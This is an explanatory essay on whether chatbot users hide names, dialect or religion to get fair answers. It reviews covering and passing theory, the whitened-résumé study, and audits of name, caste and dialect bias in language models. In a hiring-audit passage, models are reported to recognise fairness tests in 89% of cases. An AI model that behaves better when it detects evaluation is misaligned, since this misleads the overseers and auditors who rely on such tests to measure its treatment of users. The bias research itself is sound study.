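# Do users conceal their identity to get fair treatment from language models?

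## What is covering, and what would it mean to do it with a chatbot?

Covering means toning down an identity that other people hold in low regard. A gay man who never brings his partner to office parties is covering, and so is a mother who keeps quiet about her children so that her manager will not doubt her commitment. A sociologist described the practice in the 1960s and a legal scholar took it up around 2000, both with human audiences in mind. A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text how to continue a conversation. Its answers depend on the words it receives, and people's words differ with who they are. A user who suspects that a name, a turn of phrase or a mention of religion will bring a worse answer can cover by leaving it out.

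An identity cue is anything in a message, a voice or an account from which a reader or a model could guess the user's group. Cues can be stated, as when a user writes "I am Muslim", or implied by a name, an accent or a feature of dialect. African American English (AAE, which some researchers call AAVE or AAL) is a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak, and its speakers give implied cues whenever they type the way they talk. Researchers usually compare it with standard English, the variety that schools teach and most formal writing uses, which is a social norm and not a measure of correctness. Masking means deliberately removing, changing or softening an identity cue to get better treatment. It includes both covering and passing, which is a more complete kind of concealment.

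### Passing and covering

Goffman's *Stigma* (1963) starts from the difference between what strangers assume about a person and what the person could turn out to be. A stigma is an attribute that makes this difference unfavourable to the person. Whether an attribute is a stigma depends on the setting. In some American jobs, people hid their lack of a college education, while in others the few who had been to college hid that they had.

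Goffman calls a person discredited if the audience already knows about the stigma or can see it. The discredited person has to manage tension, because everyone present has noticed the stigma and is trying to act as if they haven't. If the stigma isn't visible and nobody present knows about it, the person is discreditable and has to manage information instead, deciding whether "to display or not to display; to tell or not to tell". Goffman's example is the former psychiatric patient, who is accepted by people who might withdraw that acceptance if they knew.

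People pass when they let others think they belong to a group they don't belong to, or hide their membership in one they do. People can cover even when they admit a stigma or cannot deny it, by trying to keep it from dominating the encounter. Goffman mentions a girl who gets around best on a wooden peg but uses crutches or an obviously artificial leg in company. These don't hide her disability, but she uses them so that other people can stop thinking about her leg.

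Whether a chatbot user is passing or covering depends on what information the system already has. A first message from a new account resembles a letter to a stranger. Goffman observed that letters and telephone calls allowed Black Americans who had never passed in public to project an image that a later meeting could undo. But if the user's full name or facts stored from earlier conversations already reveal their religion, leaving it out of a question is covering.

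Goffman also warned that the visibility of a sign depends on who is looking. A doctor who sees a man with notched teeth and a dull red cornea recognizes probable syphilis, which other passers-by would miss. Similarly, the reactions of a chatbot user's friends and colleagues are a poor guide to what a model can detect from a paragraph of text.

People often pass without meaning to. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula in standard English, without giving a name, gives no sign of belonging to any group but hasn't hidden anything. Goffman counted people as passing whether or not they intended to. Masking is narrower because it requires intent, so a message without identity cues is not by itself evidence of masking.

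### Yoshino's four axes

*Covering* (Yoshino, 2002), an article on American discrimination law, distinguishes passing and covering from a harsher demand, conversion. A lesbian converts if she becomes straight, passes if she presents herself as straight, and covers if she says she is a lesbian but makes that easy to ignore. The same act can count as two of these. When a lesbian couple avoids holding hands in the street, they are passing to strangers and covering to friends who know they are together.

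The demand to cover can be hard to see because it does not target the identity itself. Robin Shahar, a lawyer, lost a job at the Georgia Attorney General's Office over a same-sex commitment ceremony. Shahar's employer emphasised that neither being a lesbian nor saying so was the reason. Yoshino reads the dismissal as a penalty for failing to cover. People who cannot pass can also face such penalties, and Yoshino argues that enforced covering is the form of discrimination to which racial minorities and women remain most vulnerable. On this view, assimilation can be both a way to avoid discrimination and an effect of it, which could also apply when a user gets a good answer by deleting a sentence about herself.

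The 2002 article lists ten ways gay people cover. In a 2006 book, Yoshino reduced them to four axes meant to fit any group. He explained them briefly in an interview, Hyphen's *Yoshino Battles the Pink Elephants*: appearance is how you look, affiliation is how far you identify with the group's culture, activism is how political you are about the identity, and association is whom you spend time with. Deloitte's 2023 report *Uncovering culture*, on a survey run with Yoshino's research centre at New York University, gives workplace examples of each axis. The examples in the right-hand column below are hypothetical equivalents for chatbot use.

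| Axis | At work, from Deloitte | With a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | A worker who needs a cane does without it in the office | A speaker of AAE rewrites a question in standard English before sending it |
| Affiliation | A mother avoids talking about her children | A Muslim user who wants recipes for breaking the Ramadan fast asks for "light evening meals, no pork or alcohol" |
| Activism (Deloitte writes "advocacy") | An immigrant lets a xenophobic joke pass | A user finds a stereotype about her own group in a draft and does not object, so as not to reveal the group |
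| Association | A gay employee comes to a work function alone | A man planning a trip with his husband writes "my partner" |

A typed message has no face or clothes, so the nearest equivalent of appearance is the spelling, the grammar and the name on the account. In voice mode, an accent also counts. Affiliation carries over to chatbots most easily and activism least. At work, the immigrant stays silent in front of colleagues, whereas a user who quietly fixes a bad line in a draft may simply be saving time.

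In a Deloitte survey of 1,269 people at American companies with at least 500 employees, 60% said they had covered at work in the previous twelve months. That figure shouldn't be applied to chatbots, because it includes people who hide hearing aids, people who avoid mentioning their age, and some white men who thought that being white and male now counted against them. Workers also tended to give reasons that assume they are dealing with a person, such as not wanting others to think less of them or wanting to keep others comfortable. Few users will worry about a program's comfort, but they may still cover because they want a competent answer, and perhaps because of a lingering unease about being judged.

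Deloitte also found that 63% of the workers who covered had begun before they joined their current employer. People may well bring this habit to a chatbot, and cover without having formed any view of how the chatbot treats them.

### The model case: whitened résumés

A résumé is closer to a chatbot prompt than an office party is, because a stranger will process it and its writer can edit every cue in it beforehand. In *Whitened Résumés* (2016), Sonia Kang, Katherine DeCelles, András Tilcsik and Sora Jun studied how Black and Asian job seekers in North America "whiten" their résumés, changing or deleting parts to conceal or play down their race, and whether this works.

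The researchers began by interviewing 59 Black and Asian students who were looking for jobs or internships. Roughly a third said they whitened their résumés, and two-thirds knew others who did, according to *Applying to a company that boasts of its diversity?*, a summary of the study from Kang's university, the University of Toronto. Some replaced their first names with a middle name, an initial or something more "American-sounding". Some removed experience and achievements connected with their racial group, and some did both. In Goffman's terms, changing the name and removing the activities is an attempt to pass, while keeping the name and removing the activities is closer to covering. Other interviewees rejected the practice. One reason people gave for not whitening was that the employer had said in the advertisement that it valued diversity.

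The team tested that reason in a lab experiment, in which minority job seekers prepared résumés for job advertisements, some with a pro-diversity statement and some without. Those applying to employers with such a statement were half as likely to whiten their résumés. The interviews had shown only that people connect their masking with what they expect of the reader. The experiment changed that expectation and the masking changed too, which is much stronger evidence that the expectation drives the masking.

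Then came the field audit. The team sent 1,600 applications from invented candidates to real employers in 16 American metropolitan areas. Qualifications stayed the same across versions. Some résumés kept both the name and the race-related experience, some whitened one of the two, and some whitened both, so that a candidate called Lei might become Luke. With nothing whitened, 10% of the Black candidates' applications led to a callback; with both elements whitened, 25% did. For Asian candidates the rates were 11.5% and 21%. Whitening therefore multiplied the chance of a callback by about 2.5 for Black candidates and 1.8 for Asian ones. (The university's summary speaks of "more than twice as likely", which is right for the two groups together but too high for Asian candidates alone.)

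Employers who advertised their commitment to diversity treated unwhitened résumés no better than other employers did. Together with the laboratory result, this means that diversity statements could leave minority applicants worse off by creating what Kang calls "a false sense of security". Suppose a third of Black applicants fully whiten their résumés for an ordinary employer, and a sixth do so for an employer with a diversity statement. At the callback rates above, the average Black applicant has a 15% chance of a callback from the ordinary employer and a 12.5% chance from the one with the statement. The second employer doesn't have to be more prejudiced for this to happen, because the difference comes from fewer applicants whitening their résumés.

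Whether people hide their identity from a chatbot could depend on how fair they expect it to be, even if they are wrong. Users who have read a company's commitment to fairness, or who assume that software has no prejudices, have less reason to hide cues to their identity, whether or not the chatbot's answers are equal. A news story about biased AI, on the other hand, could lead people to hide cues that the current model ignores.

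### From résumés to prompts

The résumé audit is related to the counterfactual audit, the standard tool for studying bias in language models. A researcher sends a model the same request many times, changing only an identity cue, such as the name in the signature, and compares the answers. The repetition is needed because a model can answer the same request differently from one run to the next, so a single pair of answers is weak evidence.

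Kang's team compared the same minority candidate with and without masking. An audit that compares a Black candidate with an equally qualified white one instead measures the penalty attached to the racial cue. The two results can differ. For example, if a candidate removes a telling first name but still has a telling surname or address, masking recovers only part of the penalty.

There is also the matter of whom the system might wrong. When an employer has a model rank résumés, the person at risk is an applicant whom the model judges for somebody else. When that applicant opens a chatbot and asks for help with a cover letter, the person at risk is the user. Fairness toward the person using the chatbot is called first-person fairness, and it is the kind that a user who masks in a chat is trying to secure. Unfairness here would rarely look like a missed callback. It might be a thinner explanation,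 a more condescending tone, less ambitious career advice, or a refusal. (A model's refusal rate is the share of requests that it declines to answer.)

These losses are harder to notice than rejection. An applicant knows when no one has called, but a chatbot user gets an answer, often a decent one, and doesn't see what a different name would have brought. The user can, however, send the question again without the cue, which an applicant can hardly do. This is a counterfactual audit too small to be reliable, but it may be enough to start a habit of leaving the cue out.

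### Four links

If masking is to be a working remedy for unfair answers, four things have to be true together:

1. Effect: the cue changes the model's answer for the worse.
2. Expectation: users believe that it does.
3. Response: users alter the cue because of that belief.
4. Payoff: the altered message gets a better answer.

Kang's study is a model case because it has evidence on all four, which none of its three methods could have produced alone. The field audit gives evidence on effect and payoff, the interviews on expectation and response, and the laboratory experiment shows that response follows expectation.

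Some of these links can hold while others fail. People who expect unfairness and respond to it are masking even if the model would have treated them identically, though expectation and response alone don't make masking useful. When there is an effect without expectation, users get worse answers without knowing it. Payoff can fail even when there is an effect, because other cues survive the edit or because the removed cue carried information needed for a good answer. The user who asked for "light evening meals" may get recipes that are unsuitable after a day without food or water.

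*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), which compares stated and implied identity cues in language models, concludes that marginalised groups "effectively have to 'hide' their identity" to get the same quality of response as someone who identifies as white. This conclusion is about what the models reward. Model outputs cannot show whether any user has noticed the difference or hides anything as a result. The type of cue also matters. The models became more defensive when users stated an identity, while non-standard dialect reduced refusals to nearly zero. On that evidence, a user who wanted fewer refusals would have reason to delete "I am Black" but no reason to tidy up the grammar, although the paper also reports that dialect users received content that was less filtered.

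### Three lookalikes

Suppose a researcher watches a user type "I am Muslim" into a question about health insurance and then delete it before sending. The user may have feared a worse answer, but several other motives could also explain the edit.

The user may be protecting privacy. People can have good reasons to keep a company from storing their religion or a relative from finding it in the chat history. Someone with this motive would delete the sentence that mentions it even if the chatbot treated every religion alike, but might put it back if the conversation left no record. Someone hiding their religion to get fair treatment would have no reason to do so if they had proof that the chatbot treated every religion equally. Deleting the record afterwards wouldn't help them, because they would already have received a worse answer.

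The user may be trying to be understood, an explanation that matters most for dialect speakers and people writing in a second language. A speaker of AAE who rephrases a question because the chatbot misread it is repairing a communication failure. This case is harder to separate from masking than privacy is, because a system that misreads one group more often than another gives that group worse service, and rephrasing is a response to that unequal treatment. But the speaker is not hiding who they are, and would be content for the chatbot to know they speak AAE as long as it understood them. A masker might rewrite even a sentence that the chatbot had understood.

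Or the user may just be shifting register, the level of formality that people adjust to the occasion without much thought. Almost everyone writes differently to a bank than to a sister. Someone used to typing clipped phrases into search engines may drop greetings, slang and personal detail when addressing any machine, which also removes some identity cues. Register is the likelier explanation if white speakers of standard English leave out personal detail at the same rate as everyone else. Masking becomes more plausible if one group leaves out far more, and mostly on topics where it expects prejudice.

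A user can also have several motives at once. The same Muslim user might dislike data collection, distrust the model and tend to write briefly, and might not be able to say which of these led them to delete a cue to their identity. This makes it hard to measure the masking rate, which is either the share of a group's users who mask a cue or the share of their messages in which they do so. The choice of definition also affects the result. If 10 users in 100 mask, each in half of their messages, and all 100 write equally often, the rate is 10% by user and 5% by message. Both figures will be too high if the count includes everyone who left something out for privacy, clarity or habit.

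## Does a user's name change the answer?

Some of the job seekers who whitened their résumés changed their first names. Researchers auditing language models often start with names too, because a name is easy to swap. When the name belongs to the user, the best tests find small differences on average. When the user asks about someone else, audits have found much larger differences, mostly in models from 2023 and 2024, though two audits of 2026 models find no reliable gap. None of these studies observed users, so they test whether a name has an effect, not whether anyone hides it.

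### How the name gets to the model

A model can react to a name only if the name is in the text it receives. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's study of its own ChatGPT, describes how names usually get there. Users may include their name in a message, for instance by pasting in a résumé. ChatGPT's Memory feature can store facts from one chat to use in later ones, and the most common memory was the user's name. Users can also give their name in Custom Instructions, a short profile that the software passes to the model with every request. Some chatbots, such as Inflection's Pi, ask everyone for a first name.

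In October 2024 ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats. The other 85% may still have contained many other cues to the user's identity. Users can delete stored memories or switch the memory feature off, so withholding a name from a chatbot is easier than withholding it from an employer, who needs it to contact applicants.

### Replaying real chats under other names

The OpenAI team used 1.1 million English prompts, stripped of personal information, that paying ChatGPT subscribers had written in late 2023 and early January 2024. They sent each prompt to a model twice, telling it the user's first name and using a name from a different group each time. They replayed only the opening message of each chat, because a different first answer might have led the user to write a different second message. They used 30 names to compare men and women, and another 320 for comparisons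 that also involved race (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white).

Reading the pairs of answers by hand would have taken a very long time and exposed private chats to the readers, so the team used a second model, GPT-4o, to compare them. GPT-4o received the request and both answers, but not the name used for each. It then judged whether giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or whether neither would. In an earlier version, the team had told GPT-4o which group got which answer, and it labelled almost any difference as harmful, often even after the team swapped the groups.

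Chance creates a further problem. One request in the study asked for projects for "ECE", an abbreviation that can refer to early childhood education or to electrical and computer engineering. A model that picks between the two at random will sometimes give the teaching projects to a woman and the engineering projects to a man. To remove such coincidences, the team subtracted the pairs that ran against the stereotype from those that fitted it. For a prompt x,

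h(x) = F(x) − R(x)

where F(x) is the probability that a random pair of answers fits the stereotype and R(x) the probability that it runs the other way. The harmful-stereotype rate is the average of h(x) over all prompts.

Suppose a model suggests teaching projects to women 60% of the time and to men 40% of the time, and engineering projects otherwise. A random pair of answers, one to a woman and one to a man, fits the stereotype with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and runs against it with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The net score is 0.20, which equals the gap between 60% and 40%. If both groups got teaching projects half of the time, the score would be zero, even though a quarter of the pairs would look sexist when viewed alone. The real effect depended on the wording of the request. The mix of answers differed between the names when the request asked for "5" projects, but not when it asked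 for "some" projects.

On a random sample of chats, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% for all six models in the study. Open-ended tasks had higher rates because they leave the model more freedom. The highest rate was more than 2%, for story writing with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model. The other five models stayed below 1% on every task.

Training partly explains this. Four models had rates roughly 3 to 12 times higher before reinforcement learning, the stage of training that steers a model toward answers people prefer. For example, one user had asked "What is 44:4". Before that stage, GPT-4o mini answered that this was a ratio of adults to infants when the user's name was given as "Melissa", and answered with something about chromosomes and genetic algorithms when it was given as "Anthony". The finished model answered that 44 divided by 4 is 11 under both names.

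Stereotype rates were about twice as high when the name came from Memory as when it came from Custom Instructions. One possible reason is that ChatGPT introduces the Custom Instructions with a note to the model that the profile is irrelevant to 99% of requests.

Users who consider hiding their names probably worry more about getting a worse answer than about stereotypes in stories. GPT-4o also scored GPT-4o mini's answers on nine qualities, including accuracy, completeness and tone, and the scores showed no statistically significant difference by gender or race. There were faint patterns. For example, GPT-4o judged the answer to a woman's name to be in simpler language in 52.1% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. But human raters agreed only moderately with GPT-4o about which of two answers was simpler, so people might not notice such a difference.

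GPT-4o's stereotype ratings matched human ratings more closely for gender than for race. The correlation with human raters' average judgments was 0.86 for gender, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with 0.75 for Asian and white names, 0.67 for Black and white names, and 0.34 for Hispanic and white names. GPT-4o found fewer racial stereotypes than gender stereotypes in most areas, with the exception of restaurant tips, where a user with an Asian-sounding name might be sent to an Asian restaurant. Because its ratings agreed less with human judgments on race, the low rates it found for race are weaker evidence of fairness than the low rates it found for gender.

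### What one in a thousand amounts to

OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), a summary for the public, gives the overall rate of harmful stereotypes as around 0.1% of cases. It also reports that less than 1% of name-based differences reflected a harmful stereotype. The two figures are easy to confuse, but the second excludes requests for which the name made no difference.

A rate of 0.1% comes to 1,000 cases per million chats in which the model has the user's name. The 2% rate for story writing with GPT-3.5 Turbo came to 20,000. If the model has the name in only 15% of chats, the 0.1% rate comes to 150 cases per million chats overall, or 150,000 a day for a service that handles a billion chats daily.

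At the same rate, someone who has five chats a day with a stored name would get fewer than two such answers a year. So even if the effect is real, users are unlikely to discover it from their own chats. Those who believe their name affects the answer probably got the idea elsewhere, such as from the news or from how people have treated them.

### The same test on newer models

OpenAI made the method part of its standard evaluations, and a version of it appears in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 (the latter from July 2026) both have a section on first-person fairness. In the GPT-5.6 version, the user opens with "Hi, I'm" and a name, the model returns the greeting, and the user then asks for something like a fairytale. GPT-4o again rates the differences in the responses, but only between men's and women's names. The card gives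 the scores only in a chart.

The test uses more than 600 prompts that had drawn especially biased answers from GPT-4o mini. OpenAI considers them ten times as hard as normal traffic, so it divides the result by ten to estimate the rate in ordinary use. That estimate is unreliable for a newer model, because prompts chosen for one model's bad answers tend to make any other model look less biased than it is, even if it is just as biased on different prompts. The results can show whether OpenAI has fixed old faults, but they don't reliably show how often names affect answers in today's chats.

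The safety overview at the start of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers hacking ability, robustness, alignment and monitoring, but doesn't mention names or demographic bias. An overview need not list every test, so the omission isn't evidence that OpenAI has stopped testing whether a user's name changes the answer.

### When the name belongs to somebody else

The best-known large gaps come from a different kind of audit, in which the user asks for advice about a named person. For *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) asked GPT-4 and other models how much to offer the seller of a used bicycle, what salary to offer a new employee, and how likely someone was to win an election or a chess match. They wrote 42 prompts, tried each with 40 names and repeated every combination 100 times, for 168,000 answers.

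Names associated with white men got the best results and names associated with Black women the worst. *Why Large Language Models Like ChatGPT Treat Black- and White-Sounding Names Differently* (2024), a Stanford HAI interview with Nyarko, gives examples of the gap. The suggested price for a bicycle was $150 if the seller had a white-sounding name and $75 if the name sounded Black. For a car, the prices were $18,000 and $16,000. He attributes this to models learning the pattern from text such as old sales listings, where Black sellers may have asked for or received less. Stereotypes also favoured Black people when the question was about basketball players. In a chess scenario, results differed by gender but not by race.

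Adding detail to the prompt did not reliably reduce the gaps between groups. Describing the house for sale created a racial gap that was absent without the description, and some of GPT-4's answers included the explicit assumption that the white seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood. Adding a relevant number worked much better. With a market valuation of the car in the prompt, the offers became virtually identical for all groups, and the same happened in most other scenarios.

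Audits of hiring and similar decisions have produced conflicting results. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) lists earlier audits that found penalties for minority applicants, others that found favouritism toward women and minorities, and one in which the direction flipped between older and newer models. The size of the differences also varies. Eloundou and colleagues cite one audit in which women had about one-third higher odds of a favourable decision, and another in which recommended salaries varied by up to 5% between groups.

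Vohra and Ravikiran then ran their own test on five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They took invented job applications, credit files and emergency-room cases and changed only the names. The models rated each case from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, and ranked candidates in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of candidates, with a gap of 0.2 percentage points between groups. A candidate's place in the list mattered about as much as any demographic difference, or more.

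The models may have behaved well partly because they recognised the test. When four candidates were identical except for their names, the models ranked them equal every time, and when asked afterwards what the request had been for, they described it as a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. But when the names were hidden among candidates of varying quality, the models volunteered that description only 2% of the time and still showed no racial gap. For hiring, but not for lending or medical triage, this second test was precise enough to rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one that prompted the study, which an earlier audit of charitable aid had found.

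*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), a hiring audit from November, found no significant effect of names on scores or ranks for GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, though some other models did show effects, not all in the same direction. Adding a name to a CV changed the shortlist about as much as rerunning the same CVs did, or less in the case of GPT-6.1 Sol, so chance variation between runs would matter to an applicant at least as much as the name. With that much variation, a small but consistent bias could go undetected, so the result doesn't prove that the models are fair.

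Newer models may still be biased. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten audits to ten leading models. All ten audits found bias, but they mostly differed on which models were worst, so a user can't simply look up the fairest chatbot.

### Asking for oneself

Most of these audits test how models treat third parties, and their results can't be applied to users, partly because the two may have opposite interests. If GPT-4 suggests a low offer for Jamal Washington's bicycle, he loses money and the buyer using the chatbot may save $75. Washington also isn't the one writing to the chatbot, so he has no message in which to hide his identity. And a name on a résumé is part of the material the model has to judge, whereas a name in a stored memory is background to a request about something else.

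The two kinds of audit are most similar on salary advice, where an employer might ask what to offer Lakisha or Lakisha might ask what to request. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested salary questions from the job seeker, along with medical and legal questions. A typical user has a job offer as a software engineer in Seattle and asks what starting salary to request. Others ask whether to see a doctor about two days of unexplained weight loss, or whether their employer is breaking the law by not paying overtime. The right answers to these questions do not depend on the user's race or gender.

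The researchers put the user's first name before the question as a stored memory, copying OpenAI's method. They took names from three lists and used them in about 8.7 million of the study's 14.8 million prompts. They tested GPT-5.2 and two smaller open models, LLaMA-3.1 8B and OLMo2-7B. When names were the cue, Black and white users got nearly the same results on average. Other cues to the same identity, such as dialect, often gave different results, so near parity for names is weak evidence about users who reveal their race in some other way.

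This is the best available evidence on users' own names in a recent model, and it agrees with OpenAI's finding of equal quality. But it has two limits that matter for masking. The models had to reply with "yes", "no" or a single number, so the study could not detect differences in tone or detail. The study also tested GPT-5.2 through the developer interface, and the model may behave differently in the ChatGPT app.

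### A surname that ChatGPT replaced

Dhiraj Singha, a sociologist, asked ChatGPT to polish the English of his application for a postdoctoral fellowship in Bengaluru, India. ChatGPT improved the language but also gave him the surname Sharma. Christopher reports in *OpenAI is huge in India. Its models are steeped in caste bias* that the application did not contain Singha's surname and that ChatGPT had apparently guessed Sharma from an "s" in his email address. Sharma is associated with privileged high castes, while Singha signals that its bearer is a Dalit, a member of a group the caste system has long oppressed.

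This case differs from a résumé audit because the model had no surname to respond to and added a high-caste one, rather than giving worse help to someone with a Dalit name. If Singha had not noticed the edit, he could have applied under that surname and, in Goffman's terms, passed without intending to.

The model might have produced Sharma because of caste prejudice in its training text, or because the surname appears there often. Sharma is a very common surname, and people from dominant castes have had better access to the internet, from which models get much of their text. A model that filled in the most likely surname beginning with "s" could produce Sharma without linking it to merit. Either way, Singha has to check whether the edit changed his name.

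Tests find that models link caste with merit. *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (Center for the Study of Organized Hate, 2026) describes research in which ChatGPT-5 often completed "The sewage cleaner is" with "Dalit". When the question was who is clever, it overwhelmingly chose "Brahmin", the caste that traditionally ranks highest. Across thousands of prompts, surnames such as Sharma, Iyer, Mehta and Patel went to engineers, professors and heads of laboratories, while names that suggest a Dalit background appeared in connection with dirt and danger, or in an occasional inspiring story about overcoming hardship.

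These are associations, and OpenAI's study shows that associations don't always affect the answer to an everyday request. Finding out whether a user called Singha gets worse career advice than one called Sharma would require a counterfactual audit with Indian surnames in the model's memory. OpenAI's names came largely from American sources and covered gender and four racial groups, so its low rates don't measure caste bias.

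### What a name stands for

A first name can suggest gender, age, religion, nationality and social class as well as race, and a model that gives two names different answers may be responding to any of these. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, tried to separate some of them. They gave six models, all small enough to run locally, sentences with a blank and two first names to choose from. The models tended to choose names that were older, more popular, whiter and less typically male. Gender had the largest effect, followed by age and popularity, and race had the smallest. An audit that compares an unusual Black name with a common white one could therefore be measuring popularity as well as race. The results also varied a lot with the sentence, and filling a blank with a name is a very different task from advising a person who has that name.

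Class is even harder to remove, since names associated with Black Americans may also suggest a lower income. Salinas and colleagues therefore present their result as an effect of names. Such an effect is closer to what American law calls disparate impact, where a practice hurts one group more than another without a good justification, than to disparate treatment, where someone is treated worse because of their race.

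In the Stanford HAI interview, Nyarko describes a financial chatbot that gives more cautious investment advice to users with Black-sounding names. Because such users have less money on average, the advice might suit many of them, but it would be wrong for a wealthy one. Hiding the name would prevent the chatbot from inferring wealth from it. Stating one's wealth might work better, because the chatbot would then have the correct information. Market valuations helped in this way in the Stanford audit, but only for advice about other people, so it is uncertain whether a relevant number would help as much when the name is the user's own.

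Hiding a name may not prevent unequal treatment if other details suggest the same demographic group. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found that 18 models still ranked eight demographic groups in a fairly consistent order when the résumés were anonymous and only subtle social and cultural details remained.

However, a model may fail to connect a name with any group. Tonneau and colleagues asked their models to guess the user's race, with "unknown" as an option. For names strongly associated with Black Americans, GPT-5.2 answered "Black" in 8.6% to 35.6% of cases, depending on the list of names. LLaMA did so in 4.7% to 11.2%, and OLMo2 almost always guessed white. Across all cues, GPT-5.2's salary figures followed its own guess more closely than the race the cue was meant to signal. The figures differed by about $1,200 between prompts where it guessed Black and prompts where it guessed white.

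An average gap close to zero could hide a difference for some users. If the guess moved the figure by $1,200, and Black-associated names led to that guess at most 36% of the time, the average gap would be at most about $430. On a salary of $120,000, that is under 0.4%, which would look like parity. This is only an illustration, because the study doesn't establish that the guess caused the difference.

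Researchers also choose names that are unusually strong signals of race or gender. Tonneau and colleagues kept the 50 names most strongly associated with each combination of race and gender. Salinas and colleagues used the 40 first names that Americans most consistently associate with a particular race, and added the surnames Washington and Becker to strengthen the signal. Many Black Americans have first names that are just as common among white Americans. A Black user called Michael would probably see a smaller effect than these audits report, and would have less to gain from hiding his name.

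## Does the way a user writes change the answer?

Users can withhold their names, but their grammar, spelling and word choice can still hint at their race, region, age or schooling, and most people give these hints without thinking. When asked to describe a stranger from a sentence or two, models tend to link dialect with unflattering traits. Some chatbots have also misunderstood dialect writers or given them condescending replies. Style has affected the answer far less when the request is full of relevant facts. Like the audits of names, these studies examined how models respond, not how users behave.

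### One speaker, two voices

Wallace Lambert and colleagues developed the matched-guise test in 1960 for human listeners. The listener hears the same passage in two accents, the "guises", and answers questions about each speaker. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aligning to What?* that the test assumes any difference in the answers reflects the listener's attitude to the speaker's group, since the content is the same. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, describe a 1999 experiment in which one speaker phoned the same landlords in standard English, African American English (AAE) and Chicano English. In mostly white neighbourhoods, the AAE and Chicano English voices got appointments much less often.

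*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) used a language model in place of a human listener and tweets in place of voices. The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English (AAE), each with a translation into standard English. One began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation had "I am" instead of "I be". They put each version into a prompt such as "A person who says [tweet] tends to be". A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so they could compare the probability of "lazy" or "intelligent" after the two versions.

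For a trait x and n pairs of texts, the score is

q(x) = (1/n) × Σ log [ p(x | AAE text) / p(x | standard English text) ]

where p(x | text) is the probability of x after a prompt containing that text, and the sum runs over all n pairs. A positive score means that the model links the trait more with AAE, and a negative score that it links the trait more with standard English.

Suppose there are only two pairs. In the first, "lazy" has a probability of 0.4% after the AAE text and 0.2% after the standard English text, so the ratio is 2 and its natural logarithm is 0.69. In the second, the probability is 0.3% both times, so the ratio is 1 and the logarithm is 0. The score is the average of the two logarithms, about 0.35, so "lazy" is on average about 1.4 times as likely after AAE. Because the formula uses logarithms, a doubling in one pair and a halving in another cancel out.

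The score can register leanings that no user would see. In this example, the model would write "lazy" less than once in 200 tries after any of the texts.

### Traits, jobs and verdicts

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They took their adjectives from a series of studies, begun in 1933, in which Americans picked the traits they thought typical of different ethnic groups. The five that GPT-4 linked most strongly with AAE were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Overall, the models' top traits for AAE speakers were less favourable than those that people had chosen for Black Americans in any of the human studies, including the one from 1933. (When the prompt named the race instead, GPT-4's top five were all flattering.)

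For employment, the team replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. The average score was −0.046, meaning a typical job was about 4.5% less likely after AAE text than after standard English text. The models linked psychologists, professors and economists most strongly with standard English, and cooks, soldiers, guards and entertainers with AAE. More prestigious jobs had weaker links with AAE on average, but for GPT-3.5, the most recent model in that comparison, the trend was slight and not statistically significant.

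In another experiment, the models had to convict or acquit a defendant based only on a tweet unrelated to any crime. They convicted 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose death over life in prison in 27.7% of the AAE cases and 22.8% of the standard English cases. The rates themselves mean little because the tweets couldn't justify either verdict, but the setup also gave no reason for the rates to differ by dialect.

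Single features of AAE were enough to produce the stereotypes. These included "finna" for "about to", "ain't", a missing "is" or "are", and "-in" for "-ing". The association was stronger in texts with more of these features, so a writer who removed only some of them might weaken the stereotypes without eliminating them.

### Dialect or untidy text?

The AAE tweets and their translations differ in more than dialect. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, found that the online workers who translated the tweets were told to expand abbreviations, correct the punctuation and delete emoticons. Some also removed swear words, against their instructions, and in over 10% of pairs the AAE original contained more swearing than the translation. A model might describe the writer of the tidier text more kindly regardless of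 dialect.

Harvey's team suggests a comparison with ordinary tweets by people who weren't writing in AAE. Hofmann and colleagues had also run such a test, with 2,000 unpaired tweets in each variety, and got broadly similar results. Those tweets could differ in topic, but no translator had tidied them, so tidiness can't easily explain the result. Differences in topic can't explain the earlier result from tweets paired with translations.

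German allows a better test, because people write whole Wikipedia articles in dialect. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) took 350 articles in seven dialects, including Bavarian and Low German, and paired each with a version in standard German. They showed ten models both versions as samples from two writers, and had the models assign each of ten adjectives to one of the writers. A score of 1 means every choice fitted the stereotype, and 0 means there was no pattern. GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for "uneducated" and similar words. When it matched the writers with jobs that need more or less education, it scored 0.91, which means about 95 in 100 decisions fitted the stereotype.

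These scores measure how consistent the preference is, not how strong it is. A model had to assign "illiterate" to one of two writers and couldn't answer "neither", so even a slight preference would make it pick the same writer every time.

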